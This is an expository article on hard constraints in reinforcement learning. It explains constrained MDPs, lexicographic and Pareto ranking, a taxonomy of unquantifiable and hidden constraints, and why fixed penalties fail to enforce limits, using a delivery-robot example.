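# Hard constraints as separate objectives in reinforcement learning, and constraints that cannot be quantified

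## Rewards, costs and ways to rank policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. There are often also things the agent must never do, or may do only rarely. For example, a warehouse robot must not strike the people around it, and a car must keep its distance. The simplest way to include such a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent breaks it. Other methods treat the constraint as a separate objective, with its own number and a rule for how that number counts against the task. These methods come partly from research on safe reinforcement learning and partly from research on agents with several objectives, and researchers in the two fields sometimes use the same word differently.

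### The standard model

Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP). Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, partly by chance. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the model as

$$\langle S, A, T, I, R, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $T$ the probabilities of moving from one state to another, $I$ the distribution of starting states, $R$ the reward function and $\gamma$ a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the relevant information about the past, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.

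A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It may involve chance, so the usual notation is a probability:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \text{the probability of taking action } a \text{ in state } s$$

The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Usually later rewards count for less, which is what discounting means. A reward $r$ that arrives $t$ steps from now counts as

$$\gamma^t r, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

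With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts as 7.29. One reason for discounting, according to *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that an agent collecting a steady reward in a task with no end would otherwise have an infinite return. With $\gamma$ below 1, the return stays finite.

Because chance enters at several points, the same policy produces different returns on different runs. Its expected return is the average over all of them:

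$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over runs of the policy $\pi$.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest $J$. This makes sense because $J$ is a single number, so any two policies can be ranked or are tied.

### Two numbers instead of one

The model needs only one change to carry a constraint. In a multi-objective MDP, as Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define it, the reward is a list of numbers with one entry per objective. For a task with one constraint the list has two entries:

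$$\mathbf{R} = (r, -c)$$

The agent accumulates the task reward $r$ for doing its job. The cost $c$ records violations of the constraint or how close the agent came to one. The cost is negated so that higher is better for both $r$ and $-c$. Every policy then has two expected totals, $J_r(\pi)$ for the task and $J_c(\pi)$ for the cost.

Hayes and colleagues argue that keeping the entries separate makes an agent's decisions easier to explain. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. An agent that combines everything into one number can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. An agent with separate entries might answer that swerving would have almost eliminated the chance of breaking the vase but raised the chance of running into the dog by 0.5%, a trade-off the owner can disagree with.

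In an invented example, a delivery robot can take one of three routes through a building with a room that it must not enter.

| Route | Task reward per trip | Probability of entering the forbidden room |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.10 |
| Slow | 2 | 0 |

Each route is a policy. The cost is 1 if the robot enters the room on a trip and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost per trip equals the probability in the last column. A sensor on the door can count entries, but many real constraints cannot be measured so easily.

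Which route is best? Sometimes two numbers settle such a question without any further rule. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A fourth route that earned 4 and entered the room with probability 0.15 would be a plain mistake, since Middle earns more and enters less often. Among the three routes in the table there is no such pair:

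- Fast earns more than Middle (10 against 5) but enters more often (0.20 against 0.10).
- Middle earns more than Slow (5 against 2) but enters more often (0.10 against 0).
- Fast earns more than Slow (10 against 2) but enters more often (0.20 against 0).

So dominance rules out none of the three policies. Hayes and colleagues describe this as a partial ordering, in which some pairs of policies can be ranked but others can't until someone specifies how the objectives relate.

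The check covers only the three fixed routes. A policy that tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose between Fast and Slow earns 6 on average and enters with probability 0.10. That dominates Middle, which earns 5 at the same risk. The people responsible should decide whether such a policy is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a treatment plan that picks their medicine at random.

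### Four ways to choose

Something has to turn the two numbers into a choice, and there are four common ways of doing it.

- A weighted sum multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and picks the policy with the highest total. A fixed penalty is the version $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$ with a constant $\lambda$; it can leave some policies unreachable whatever the weight.
- A limit on the cost picks the highest $J_r(\pi)$ among the policies with $J_c(\pi) \le d$, where $d$ is the limit. The model with such a limit attached is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).
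- Strict priority, or lexicographic order, compares policies on the constraint first and looks at task reward only when they tie. It needs no number $d$, and Skalse and colleagues count it an advantage that the designer need not know beforehand what level of safety is attainable.
- The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. It postpones the choice, and a person or a later rule picks from the set.

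*From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) lists lexicographic order, or strict priority, among the refinements of Pareto dominance. If one policy dominates another, it also ranks higher under strict priority, which also ranks pairs of policies that dominance leaves unranked. A limit works differently, because once a policy is within the limit, reducing its cost further does not improve its rank.

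### What "hard" can mean

A hard constraint is a requirement that no amount of task reward can justify violating. This definition doesn't specify how reliably the policy must meet the requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven formulations. Ignoring discounting and limits that change over time, they differ mainly in which of four requirements they impose. The cost at step $t$ is written $c_t$, and the total over a run is $C$.

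- Met on average: $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$. Bad runs may occur if good ones make up for them.
- Met with a stated probability: $\Pr_\pi(C \le d) \ge 1 - \delta$. A share $\delta$ of runs may break the limit, by any amount.
- Met on every run: $\Pr_\pi(C \le d) = 1$. The total stays within the limit each time.
- Met at every step: $\Pr_\pi(c_t \le d) = 1$ for all $t$. No single moment may exceed the limit.

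One of the seven is a hybrid that limits the cost at each step but only on average over runs, so "at every step" does not by itself mean that the limit holds in every run.

The routes show how much these can differ. A run here is a shift of ten independent trips. Another policy, Switch, takes Middle until the robot first enters the room, then takes Slow for the rest of the shift.

| Requirement for a ten-trip shift | Fast | Middle | Switch | Slow |
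|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one entry on average | fails (2.0) | meets (1.0) | meets (0.65) | meets (0) |
| At most one entry in at least 70% of shifts | fails (38%) | meets (74%) | meets (100%) | meets (100%) |
| At most one entry in every shift | fails | fails | meets | meets |
| No entry at any step | fails | fails | fails | meets |

Middle satisfies the first two requirements, but about 26% of its shifts contain two or more entries. Switch never enters more than once per shift, and it enters once in about 65% of shifts. It earns roughly 39.5 per shift, compared with 20 for Slow and 50 for Middle. Switch's choices depend on whether it has already entered the room, so the state must include that fact. Wachi and colleagues prove more generally that a budget for the whole run is equivalent to a limit at each step, if the step limit is whatever remains of the budget.

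Whether each requirement in the table is stricter than the one above depends on the numbers in them. A robot that stays out of the room in nine shifts out of ten, but gets stuck in a loop in the tenth and enters thirty times, easily meets the 70% requirement. It still fails the requirement in the first row, because it averages three entries per shift. If the cost can vary in size, a run can also meet the step limit and break the run limit, or the reverse. Twenty steps at a cost of 1 each are within a step limit of 1 but exceed a run limit of 5, while a single step at a cost of 4 exceeds the step limit but stays within the run limit.

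Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also state that constraining an average and constraining a probability are not equivalent. However, the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations, and Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a probability constraint with an easier one on the average. If the robot averages at most 0.10 entries per shift, then at most 10% of its shifts contain any entry. Middle averages one entry per shift, so its bound is 100%, which is no help.

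A stated probability also needs a period over which it applies. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, attach the probability to each time step, whereas Mestres and colleagues attach it to the whole trajectory, so the robot must stay in the safe set from start to finish with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Middle is clean on 90% of trips but only about 35% of ten-trip shifts, so reporting only the per-trip figure would make it look safer.

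Because costs are never negative, a constraint that limits the average cost to zero also rules out a positive cost on any run or at any step. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this in *SB-TRPO* to replace the requirement that the agent never visits an unsafe state with the requirement that its expected cost is exactly zero. A constraint that must hold only with a stated probability is weaker, since it still lets a share $\delta$ of runs contain a violation. Of the policies in the table, only Slow has an expected cost of zero, and it earns a fifth as much as Fast. Wachi and colleagues likewise expect lower task reward from formulations that demand certainty.

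Authors disagree about which of these deserves the word "hard". Wagner and colleagues reserve it for zero cost at all times with probability one. They call a positive limit on expected cost soft and consider it suitable for things like battery use or wear. Brunke and colleagues place limits on expected total cost, along with penalties, in the lowest of their three levels of safety, where constraint satisfaction is "encouraged". In *Safe and Balanced*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) impose the same kind of limit and call it a hard constraint. With a limit of 0.10 entries per trip, Middle therefore satisfies a hard constraint in Gu and colleagues' terms, but only a soft one in the other two groups' terms. Because usage varies, readers need the formula to know what an agent's "hard constraint" requires.

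The right requirement depends largely on whether the harm averages out. Hayes and colleagues draw this distinction for objectives in general. A daily commuter may be content to balance time against money over many journeys, but a patient has to live with the outcome of one course of treatment, whatever the average over other patients.

### The finished policy and the policies before it

Training produces a long series of policies, and a constraint on the last one does not restrict the earlier ones. If the robot uses Fast for its first 1,000 trips and Slow for every trip after that, the final policy meets all four requirements, even though the robot entered the forbidden room about 200 times during training.

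Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms learn a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during learning. This is acceptable if training takes place in simulation, or somewhere else where violations do no damage, as Wagner and colleagues assume. It is not acceptable if the robot learns in the building itself. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses constraints that must hold with probability one even during training, and mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as uses. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, algorithms with guarantees during training typically limit the cost at each step, while those that limit the total cost typically aim for safety only after training has converged. An agent that learns from previously recorded data avoids the problem because it takes no actions while it learns.

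Mestres and colleagues propose an intermediate method. At each update, it considers only changes that should keep the policy within its constraint, and picks the one closest to the change that would most improve the task. If the first policy is safe, with high probability every later one exceeds the limit by no more than a small margin. This margin is the bias in the estimates plus an error that shrinks as the agent makes more trial runs per update, and a designer can tighten the limit in advance to compensate for it. The probability that the guarantee fails grows with the number of updates. Mestres and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments on a humanoid robot and a drone do not satisfy all the assumptions of the proof.

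Even a perfect guarantee of this type limits only a policy's average or probability of violation, so individual trips can still go wrong. If a robot took Middle on all 1,000 training trips, every policy it used would meet a limit of 0.10 entries per trip, but it would still enter the room about 100 times.

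## Sorting the constraint by what can be measured

A limit on entries to the forbidden room works only because a sensor on the door counts them. Other constraints come with less information. A simulator may report that a design failed a test but not how badly, and sometimes nobody has written the rule down. Engineers who use computer simulations to search for good designs have the same problem. They use a solver, a program that repeatedly proposes a design, runs the simulation on it and reads the outputs, usually without access to the simulation's inner workings. *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) sorts constraints by what a solver can find out about them.

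### Four questions about a constraint

The taxonomy consists of four yes/no questions.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the solver learn the degree of compliance or violation? | Quantifiable (Q) | Nonquantifiable (N) |
| Do the simulation's outputs still mean something after a violation? | Relaxable (R) | Unrelaxable (U) |
| Can the solver check compliance without running the simulation? | A priori (A) | Simulation-based (S) |
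| Did the problem statement include the constraint? | Known (K) | Hidden (H) |

The initials in the middle column give the taxonomy its name, QRAK. The journal version, which appeared online in 2023, reverses them to KARQ.

A constraint is quantifiable if the solver receives a measure of how far a result is from the boundary on at least one side. For example, a ten-second limit on a simulation is quantifiable even if the computer stops any run that takes longer. A run of 9.8 seconds passed by 0.2 seconds, although nobody learns how long a stopped run would have taken. For a nonquantifiable constraint, the solver receives only a yes or a no. Le Digabel and Wild give the example of a simulator that raises a flag if toxicity reached a certain level, without recording when this happened or how high the toxicity was. In another example, the simulator reports whether power consumption stayed under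 100 W, but gives no reading.

Toxicity and power are physical quantities, so a constraint on either is "nonquantifiable" only because of what the simulator reports to the solver. A power constraint becomes quantifiable if someone changes the simulator to output the wattage. A designer can sometimes also construct a measure of violation for a constraint that seems to be yes/no. Le Digabel and Wild's *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Black-Box Simulation-Based Optimization* (online supplement, 2016) describes a problem in which monitoring devices must not stand in forests or lakes. The violation can be measured as the distance from a forbidden placement to the nearest permitted location. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) does something similar for requirements written as logical formulas, using a "robustness" score for how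 strongly a run satisfies or breaks each one.

When a solver can measure how far a design is from meeting the constraint, it can fit a curve through the measured values and estimate where the boundary lies. When it can only learn whether a design passes, it has to train a classifier, which sorts designs into those likely to pass and those likely to fail.

A constraint is relaxable if the outputs can still be trusted when a design violates it. A budget is relaxable because simulating an over-budget design still gives correct results. *Quantifying uncertainty with ensembles of surrogates for blackbox optimization* (2021) gives an example of an unrelaxable constraint, that a length can't be negative, since a design with a negative length is meaningless. A solver may therefore try designs that break a relaxable constraint, as long as its final proposal satisfies it, but every design it tries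 must satisfy the unrelaxable ones.

A single problem can contain several of these classes. The supplement discusses a simulated plant for making styrene, a chemical used in plastics, with eleven constraints that need a simulation to check. Seven are quantifiable, including a minimum purity of 0.99. The other four are flags that show whether particular numerical methods inside the simulation converged. The simulation also stops early for 60% of designs chosen at random from a given range, for reasons unrelated to those flags. These failures reveal a hidden constraint, a condition that designs must satisfy but that nobody has stated.

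### Why hidden constraints form one class

Four yes/no questions could give sixteen classes, but the taxonomy has only nine. Eight are for known constraints and one is for hidden constraints. Le Digabel and Wild give a reason for each answer that a hidden constraint cannot have:

- It cannot be a priori, because a solver cannot check a rule in advance without having the rule.
- It cannot be quantifiable, because the solver does not know what to measure.
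- It cannot be relaxable, because if the outputs stayed meaningful after a violation, nothing would reveal that a violation had occurred.

Software that works as intended can still have hidden constraints. Le Digabel and Wild give the example of a simulation that takes the logarithm of its input $x$, and so fails whenever $x \le 0$. The constraint is hidden if the solver was not given the requirement that $x$ be positive. *Towards a Systematic Development Process of Optimization Methods* (2016) therefore goes too far when it calls hidden constraints the worst kind because they essentially mean dealing with faulty software. Documentation can be enough to make a hidden constraint known. For example, an unexplained error number is a hidden constraint, but it becomes a known yes/no constraint once the manual explains it.

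### Where the fit with reinforcement learning is loose

In reinforcement learning, the environment corresponds to the simulation and the policy to the design. Most of the field's methods require someone to decide first what to measure. For example, all seven formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues start from a cost function or a set of unsafe states. The survey covers numerical constraints and only briefly mentions attempts to state constraints in formal logic or ordinary language.

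Unlike a design, a policy is run many times, and chance affects the outcome. The sensor on the forbidden room gives only a yes or no for each trip, so the constraint is nonquantifiable for a single trip. Over many trips, however, the share in which the robot enters the room measures the degree to which the policy violates the constraint. Mestres and colleagues estimate the probability they limit by averaging the yes/no answers from many runs. This average measures how often the robot fails, not how badly, so a robot that puts one wheel over the threshold counts the same as one that drives to the middle of the room.

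Before it moves, the robot can use a map to check whether its next move would take it into the room, but to find out how often a whole policy ends up there, someone generally has to run the policy or know all the probabilities in the environment. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related distinction between explicit constraints, which a program can evaluate with a formula, and implicit ones, for which the designer must train a model to judge whether an action in a given state is allowed.

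A constraint is relaxable if the outputs remain valid when it is violated, even if the violation would be unacceptable in the world. For example, a simulator can correctly calculate the concentration of a drug in a simulated patient's blood after a fatal dose. The constraint on the dose is then relaxable, although no real patient should ever receive that dose. A numerical method that fails to converge harms nobody but makes the outputs worthless, so the requirement that it converge is unrelaxable. The forbidden room is a relaxable constraint because a robot that enters it still completes its delivery and earns a valid reward. It can also be a hard constraint. If the robot trains in the real building, a valid reward does not justify letting it enter the room.

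The fit is worst for hidden constraints. Suppose the delivery robot blocks a fire exit whenever it waits for the lift, and its designers never thought about fire exits. The robot still receives its reward, and every log looks normal. This constraint is both hidden and relaxable, a combination that Le Digabel and Wild exclude as undetectable. The exclusion makes sense for a solver, which has nothing to act on if all its outputs are valid. But the blocked exit puts people in the building at risk even if nothing detects it. For an agent, it is therefore better to call a constraint hidden whenever nobody stated it to the learner, even if no failure would ever reveal it.

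### Four meanings of "unquantifiable"

People call a constraint unquantifiable for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

- There is only a yes/no report. The door sensor registers an entry but not how far the robot went in.
- There is no signal. Nobody installed a sensor, or nobody thought of the rule.
- There is no agreed measure. "Do not humiliate anyone" has no unit, and people can reasonably dispute any score that stands in for it.
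- There is no agreed exchange rate with reward. Everyone accepts the count of entries, but nobody can say how many deliveries one entry is worth.

Treating the constraint as a separate objective removes the need for an exchange rate between reward and cost, but the cost still has to be measured. A limit, strict priority and Pareto dominance all need some value for the expected cost $J_c(\pi)$.

Suppose the sensor works, but nobody agrees how much task reward an entry is worth on the three routes. Nobody can then justify a fixed penalty, because its weight $\lambda$ is that amount. Three other methods need no weight. A limit of 0.10 entries per trip selects Middle, strict priority selects Slow, and the Pareto front keeps all three routes. There is still a trade-off. If the robot may choose between Fast and Slow at random, tightening the limit by 0.01 reduces task reward by 0.4 per trip. But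 the designer can calculate this rate afterwards and does not have to state one beforehand.

Search methods for engineering design can avoid the weight in the same way. Between two designs that violate the constraints, the algorithm in *Adaptive direct search algorithms with relaxable and quantifiable constraints* (Audet, Denorme and colleagues, 2026) ranks one higher if it is better on either the objective or the amount of violation and no worse on the other. It also lowers the largest violation it allows as the search goes on. The method therefore requires the violation to be measured.

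If the sensor is missing, the recorded cost is 0 for every route, so all three appear to meet any limit. They also tie under strict priority, so task reward decides. Fast dominates the other two because it earns more at the same recorded cost. Every method therefore selects Fast, as it would with no constraint. The records show perfect compliance, even though Fast enters the room on one trip in five.

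If a constraint is reported only as met or violated, a method can still reject violations but may rank them badly. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (Hellwig and Beyer, 2018) describes a common form of strict priority. Any design that satisfies the constraints ranks above any that does not, and designs that fail are ranked by how badly they fail. The objective breaks ties between designs that fail equally badly. Suppose design A is cheap and has twice the permitted toxicity, while design B costs more and is 1% over the limit. If toxicity is measured, B ranks higher. If it is only flagged as too high, the two designs tie and A ranks higher because it is cheaper, so the search moves away from the limit it needs to find. A reinforcement learning agent can reduce this problem by counting violations over many runs, but only if its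 policies differ in how often they violate the constraint.

The lack of an agreed measure is a different problem, because there are plenty of numbers to choose from. Imagine a customer service agent that can use one of two styles, with these results per 1,000 conversations:

| Style | Replies containing an insult | Complaints of humiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 8 | 2 |
| Sarcastic | 0 | 9 |

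A limit of three insults allows only Sarcastic, whereas a limit of three complaints allows only Blunt. Both limits are precise enough for an algorithm to enforce, but we can't determine from the limits or the algorithm which count better represents humiliation.

Even when every constraint has a good measure, combining the violations into one number can bring back an exchange rate between constraints. Audet and colleagues add up the squares of all violations. Without rescaling, 10 W too much power contributes 100 to the total, while 0.5 metres per second too much speed contributes 0.25. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) divides each violation by a running average of the largest violations seen for that constraint, then takes the maximum instead of the sum. This removes the units, but recent experience then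 determines how much each constraint counts. A designer can avoid such comparisons by giving each constraint its own limit.

### Three constraints sorted

The delivery robot's speed limit of 1.5 metres per second is known and quantifiable, since a speed of 1.7 exceeds it by 0.2. It is also relaxable, because a trip above the limit still gives valid data. Whether the robot can check the constraint in advance depends on whether it limits the commanded speed or the actual speed, so the designer should specify which. Software can cap the speed command before it reaches the motors, but the robot can measure its actual speed on a sloping floor only by driving.

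A crash flag can be ambiguous, because "crash" may refer to the robot or to the software. If the flag is documented to mean that the robot hit a shelf, the constraint is known and reports only yes or no. It is relaxable if the simulation continues correctly after the collision and unrelaxable if everything after that point is meaningless. If the flag means only that the simulation stopped for some unknown reason, the constraint is hidden. The designer can often get more information by recording the force of the impact or adding separate error codes.

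"Do not humiliate the customer" is known, because someone stated it. It is relaxable, because after a violation the conversation can continue and a sale still counts as a sale. A program can screen a draft reply before sending it, but whether the reply humiliates someone depends partly on the customer. The taxonomy stops being useful at the question of degree. Once someone attaches a score from 1 to 7, the constraint appears quantifiable, like the speed limit, but people disagree about it as much as before. Le Digabel and Wild ask whether a measure of degree is available, but for constraints on how an agent treats people, a designer also has to ask whether those affected would accept the measure.

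When no formula is available, most methods learn a substitute from data. *Optimization with constraint learning* (Fajemisin, Maragno and den Hertog, 2024) surveys ways to learn a constraint from examples that satisfy it, examples that break it, or both. *Binary, unrelaxable and hidden constraints in blackbox optimization* (2019) uses classifiers to guide a search, and *Surrogate-Based Optimization of System Architectures Subject to Hidden Constraints* (2025) predicts the probability that a simulation will succeed, in a jet engine problem where half the simulations fail. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers methods that infer constraints from the behaviour of experts. These methods do not necessarily learn how badly a constraint is violated. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from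 Expert Demonstrations* (2024), each action in a given state is either forbidden or allowed, and the learned model gives it a score between 0 and 1, with a cut-off at 0.5. A score of 0.1 indicates a more confident classification than 0.4, but not necessarily a worse violation.

Most of the evidence for constrained optimisation methods comes from problems with easier constraints. Hellwig and Beyer reviewed benchmark suites for evolutionary algorithms, which search by varying and selecting candidate designs, and report that the constraints are usually known, quantifiable and checkable in advance. Good results on these suites are weak evidence that a method can handle a constraint that gives only a pass/fail flag or one that is unstated.

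The table below matches types of constraint to methods worth considering. A constraint can belong in more than one row.

| Type of constraint | Example | Candidate methods |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable before acting | Speed command sent to the motors | Cap or block the action |
| Measurable only by running the policy | Actual speed on a slope | Limit on the cost, strict priority or Pareto front |
| Measurable, with no agreed exchange rate | Entries to the forbidden room | Limit on the cost, strict priority or Pareto front, but no fixed penalty |
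| Yes/no report | Documented collision flag | Record the underlying quantity if possible; otherwise limit the probability of a violation or train a classifier |
| Hidden, with failures that reveal it | Unexplained simulator crash | Add error codes; predict the probability of failure |
| Hidden, with no signal | Blocked fire exit | Infer rules from expert behaviour; restrict the agent's actions; have people inspect its behaviour |
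| No agreed measure | "Do not humiliate the customer" | Train a cost model on human judgements; have people review difficult cases |

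## Why a fixed penalty does not state a hard constraint

With a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ for each entry to the forbidden room, the three routes have these totals:

$$\text{Fast: } 10 - 0.20\lambda \qquad \text{Middle: } 5 - 0.10\lambda \qquad \text{Slow: } 2$$

| Penalty per entry | Fast | Middle | Slow | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 3 | 2 | Fast |
| 35 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | Fast |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Fast and Slow tie |
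| 45 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | Slow |
| 60 | −2 | −1 | 2 | Slow |

The robot takes Fast at any penalty below 40 and Slow at any penalty above 40. Middle would need a penalty above 50 to beat Fast and one below 30 to beat Slow, so no penalty makes the robot take it. This is a problem if the building's managers allow at most 0.10 entries per trip, because Middle is then the best of the three routes.

### The shape of the trade-off

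Each route can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the probability of entering on the horizontal axis and the task reward on the vertical axis. For a given penalty, points with the same total lie on a straight line with slope $\lambda$, and higher lines have higher totals. The best route is the first point that a line with this slope touches as it moves down from above all the points.

The ruler can touch only points on the convex envelope, the line a string would follow if stretched over the points from above. Here the envelope runs straight from Slow to Fast with a slope of 40, which is why the choice flips at a penalty of 40. At a probability of 0.10, the envelope has a height of 6. Middle earns only 5, so it lies below the envelope and the ruler never touches it.

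If Middle earned 7 instead, it would push the string up, and any penalty between 30 and 50 would select it. Designers rarely know the shape of this curve before training, so they usually don't know which levels of risk a penalty can produce.

### Experiments with fixed coefficients

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong way to impose non-negotiable requirements on neural networks. Their first example is a small mathematical problem in which lower values are better:

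$$\text{minimise } \cos x \quad \text{subject to } \sin x \le \epsilon, \qquad 0 \le x \le \pi/2$$

Since $\cos x$ falls as $x$ grows, the solution is the largest $x$ that the constraint allows, $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. For a limit of $\epsilon = 0.6$ that is about 0.64, where $\cos x = 0.8$. The penalised version is to minimise $\cos x + c \sin x$ for some fixed coefficient $c$. This curve bends downwards over the whole interval, so its lowest point is always at one of the two ends:

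- If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x = 1$ and the violation is as large as it can be.
- If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at $x = 0$, which satisfies the constraint but gives $\cos x = 1$ instead of 0.8.
- If $c$ is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

For limits between 0 and 1, no fixed coefficient gives the constrained solution. Optimisation theory suggests trying the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint that balances it against the objective at the solution. For $\epsilon = 0.6$ the multiplier is 0.75, but using 0.75 as a fixed coefficient leads to $x = \pi/2$ and the worst possible violation. At that coefficient, the constrained solution is the highest point of the penalised curve. A method that adjusts the multiplier during training found the solution at every limit Ramirez and colleagues tried, although they had to damp the adjustments to make it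 converge.

This example proves that a penalty can fail completely, but not that it often does. Two experiments better illustrate the practical difficulty. In the first, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active. They searched for a suitable penalty coefficient by repeatedly narrowing the range, and each attempt required a full training run.

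| Run | Coefficient | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Ramirez and colleagues stopped after seven runs because they accepted any result within one percentage point of 50%. Strictly speaking, the last network exceeds the limit. A designer who only had to stay below 50% could have stopped after the second run. Ramirez and colleagues say that run's extra sparsity reduced performance, but its accuracy on the training data was 99.97%, compared with 99.99% for the last run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tuning a coefficient takes repeated training runs, but only weak evidence that overshooting the target does harm.

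The second experiment used 400 points in two equal classes, which a simple classifier can separate almost perfectly. The average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%, which forces the classifier to give up some accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty coefficients from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest, up to 1, left the average between 50% and 54%. The next, 2.15, raised the average to 75% and gave an accuracy of 74%. The remaining five raised the average to 89% or more, and accuracy fell to about 50%.

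They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes, which determine how quickly the multiplier changes, in the method that adjusts it. Fifteen of the 20 reached the 70% target, with an accuracy of 84%. The five smallest missed it because the multiplier grew too slowly.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a penalty between 1 and 2.15 that reaches the target. The multiplier settled at 1.83 in the successful runs, so a fixed penalty near that value is the obvious one to try. But they found this value by solving the constrained problem, which makes the fixed penalty unnecessary.

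### Relaxing a requirement without noticing

Even when a designer has found the right coefficient, someone who reads "0.221" in a configuration file cannot tell that it stands for a 50% limit on active weights. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering the coefficient from 0.221 to 0.178 looks like routine tuning, but it raises the share of active weights from 50.5% to 54.2%.

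The effect on the delivery robot could be much larger. Suppose its designers use a penalty of 45, which selects Slow. Customers complain about slow deliveries, so an engineer lowers the penalty to 35. The robot switches to Fast and enters the forbidden room on one trip in five, although nobody decided to allow that. If the designers had set a limit on entries instead, the engineer would have had to raise it from 0 to 0.20 per trip to get the same behavior.

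The same thing can happen when the penalty stays the same. If a new lift raises the task reward on Fast from 10 to 12, Fast's total at a penalty of 45 becomes 3, which is more than Slow's 2. The robot then starts entering the room because deliveries have become more valuable, which a hard constraint is supposed to prevent.

### When a penalty gives the right answer

Ramirez and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty can recover the constrained solution when the problem is convex, meaning that the objective and the constraint function each curve upwards or are straight. If the constrained solution has a Lagrange multiplier and is not at the edge of the range being searched, it is also a minimum of the penalised problem when the penalty coefficient equals that multiplier.

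For example, suppose the task is to minimise $(x-3)^2$ with $x$ at most 1. The solution is $x = 1$. With a penalty of $cx$, the minimum is at

$$x = 3 - \frac{c}{2}$$

so $c = 4$ gives exactly 1, and other coefficients give other limits. The coefficient is right only for this objective, however. If the objective changes to $(x-4)^2$, the same penalty gives $x = 2$ and breaks the limit.

Another option is to penalise only the part of the cost that exceeds the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties of this kind from their criticism. With a limit of 0.10 entries per trip, Fast exceeds the limit by 0.10 and the other two routes don't exceed it at all. The totals become

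$$\text{Fast: } 10 - 0.10\lambda \qquad \text{Middle: } 5 \qquad \text{Slow: } 2$$

Now every penalty above 50 selects Middle. The sine and cosine problem also becomes solvable. With a limit of 0.5, any coefficient above about 1.73 on the excess gives the constrained solution.

But the designers have to calculate the excess from the average over many trips, because penalising the excess on each trip separately gives a different result. A single trip has a cost of either 0 or 1, so an entry exceeds the limit by 0.90. The expected penalty is then $0.18\lambda$ for Fast and $0.09\lambda$ for Middle. This is the original fixed penalty on a slightly different scale, so again no value of $\lambda$ selects Middle. A standard reinforcement learning agent receives its reward step by step, so penalising the average requires additions to the usual training procedure.

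### Very large penalties

Another approach is to make the penalty so large that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) proves that a large enough penalty guarantees compliance with a limit on the average cost. The method includes the cost so far in the agent's state, so its actions can depend on how much more cost the limit allows. A run loses $\lambda C$ if its total cost $C$ exceeds the limit $d$, and otherwise keeps its full reward.

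Every optimal policy then satisfies the average limit if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{safe}}}{\phi}$$

Here $R_{\text{free}}$ is the highest expected reward without any constraint, and $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the highest expected reward for a policy that stays within the limit on every run. $\phi$ is the limit minus the most that runs staying within the limit can contribute to the expected cost.

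For the delivery robot, take each trip as a run and set the limit at 0.10. Any entry costs 1 and exceeds the limit, while a trip without an entry costs nothing, so $\phi = 0.10$. The best reward is 10 without the constraint and 2 without any entries. The bound is therefore

$$\lambda \ge \frac{10 - 2}{0.10} = 80$$

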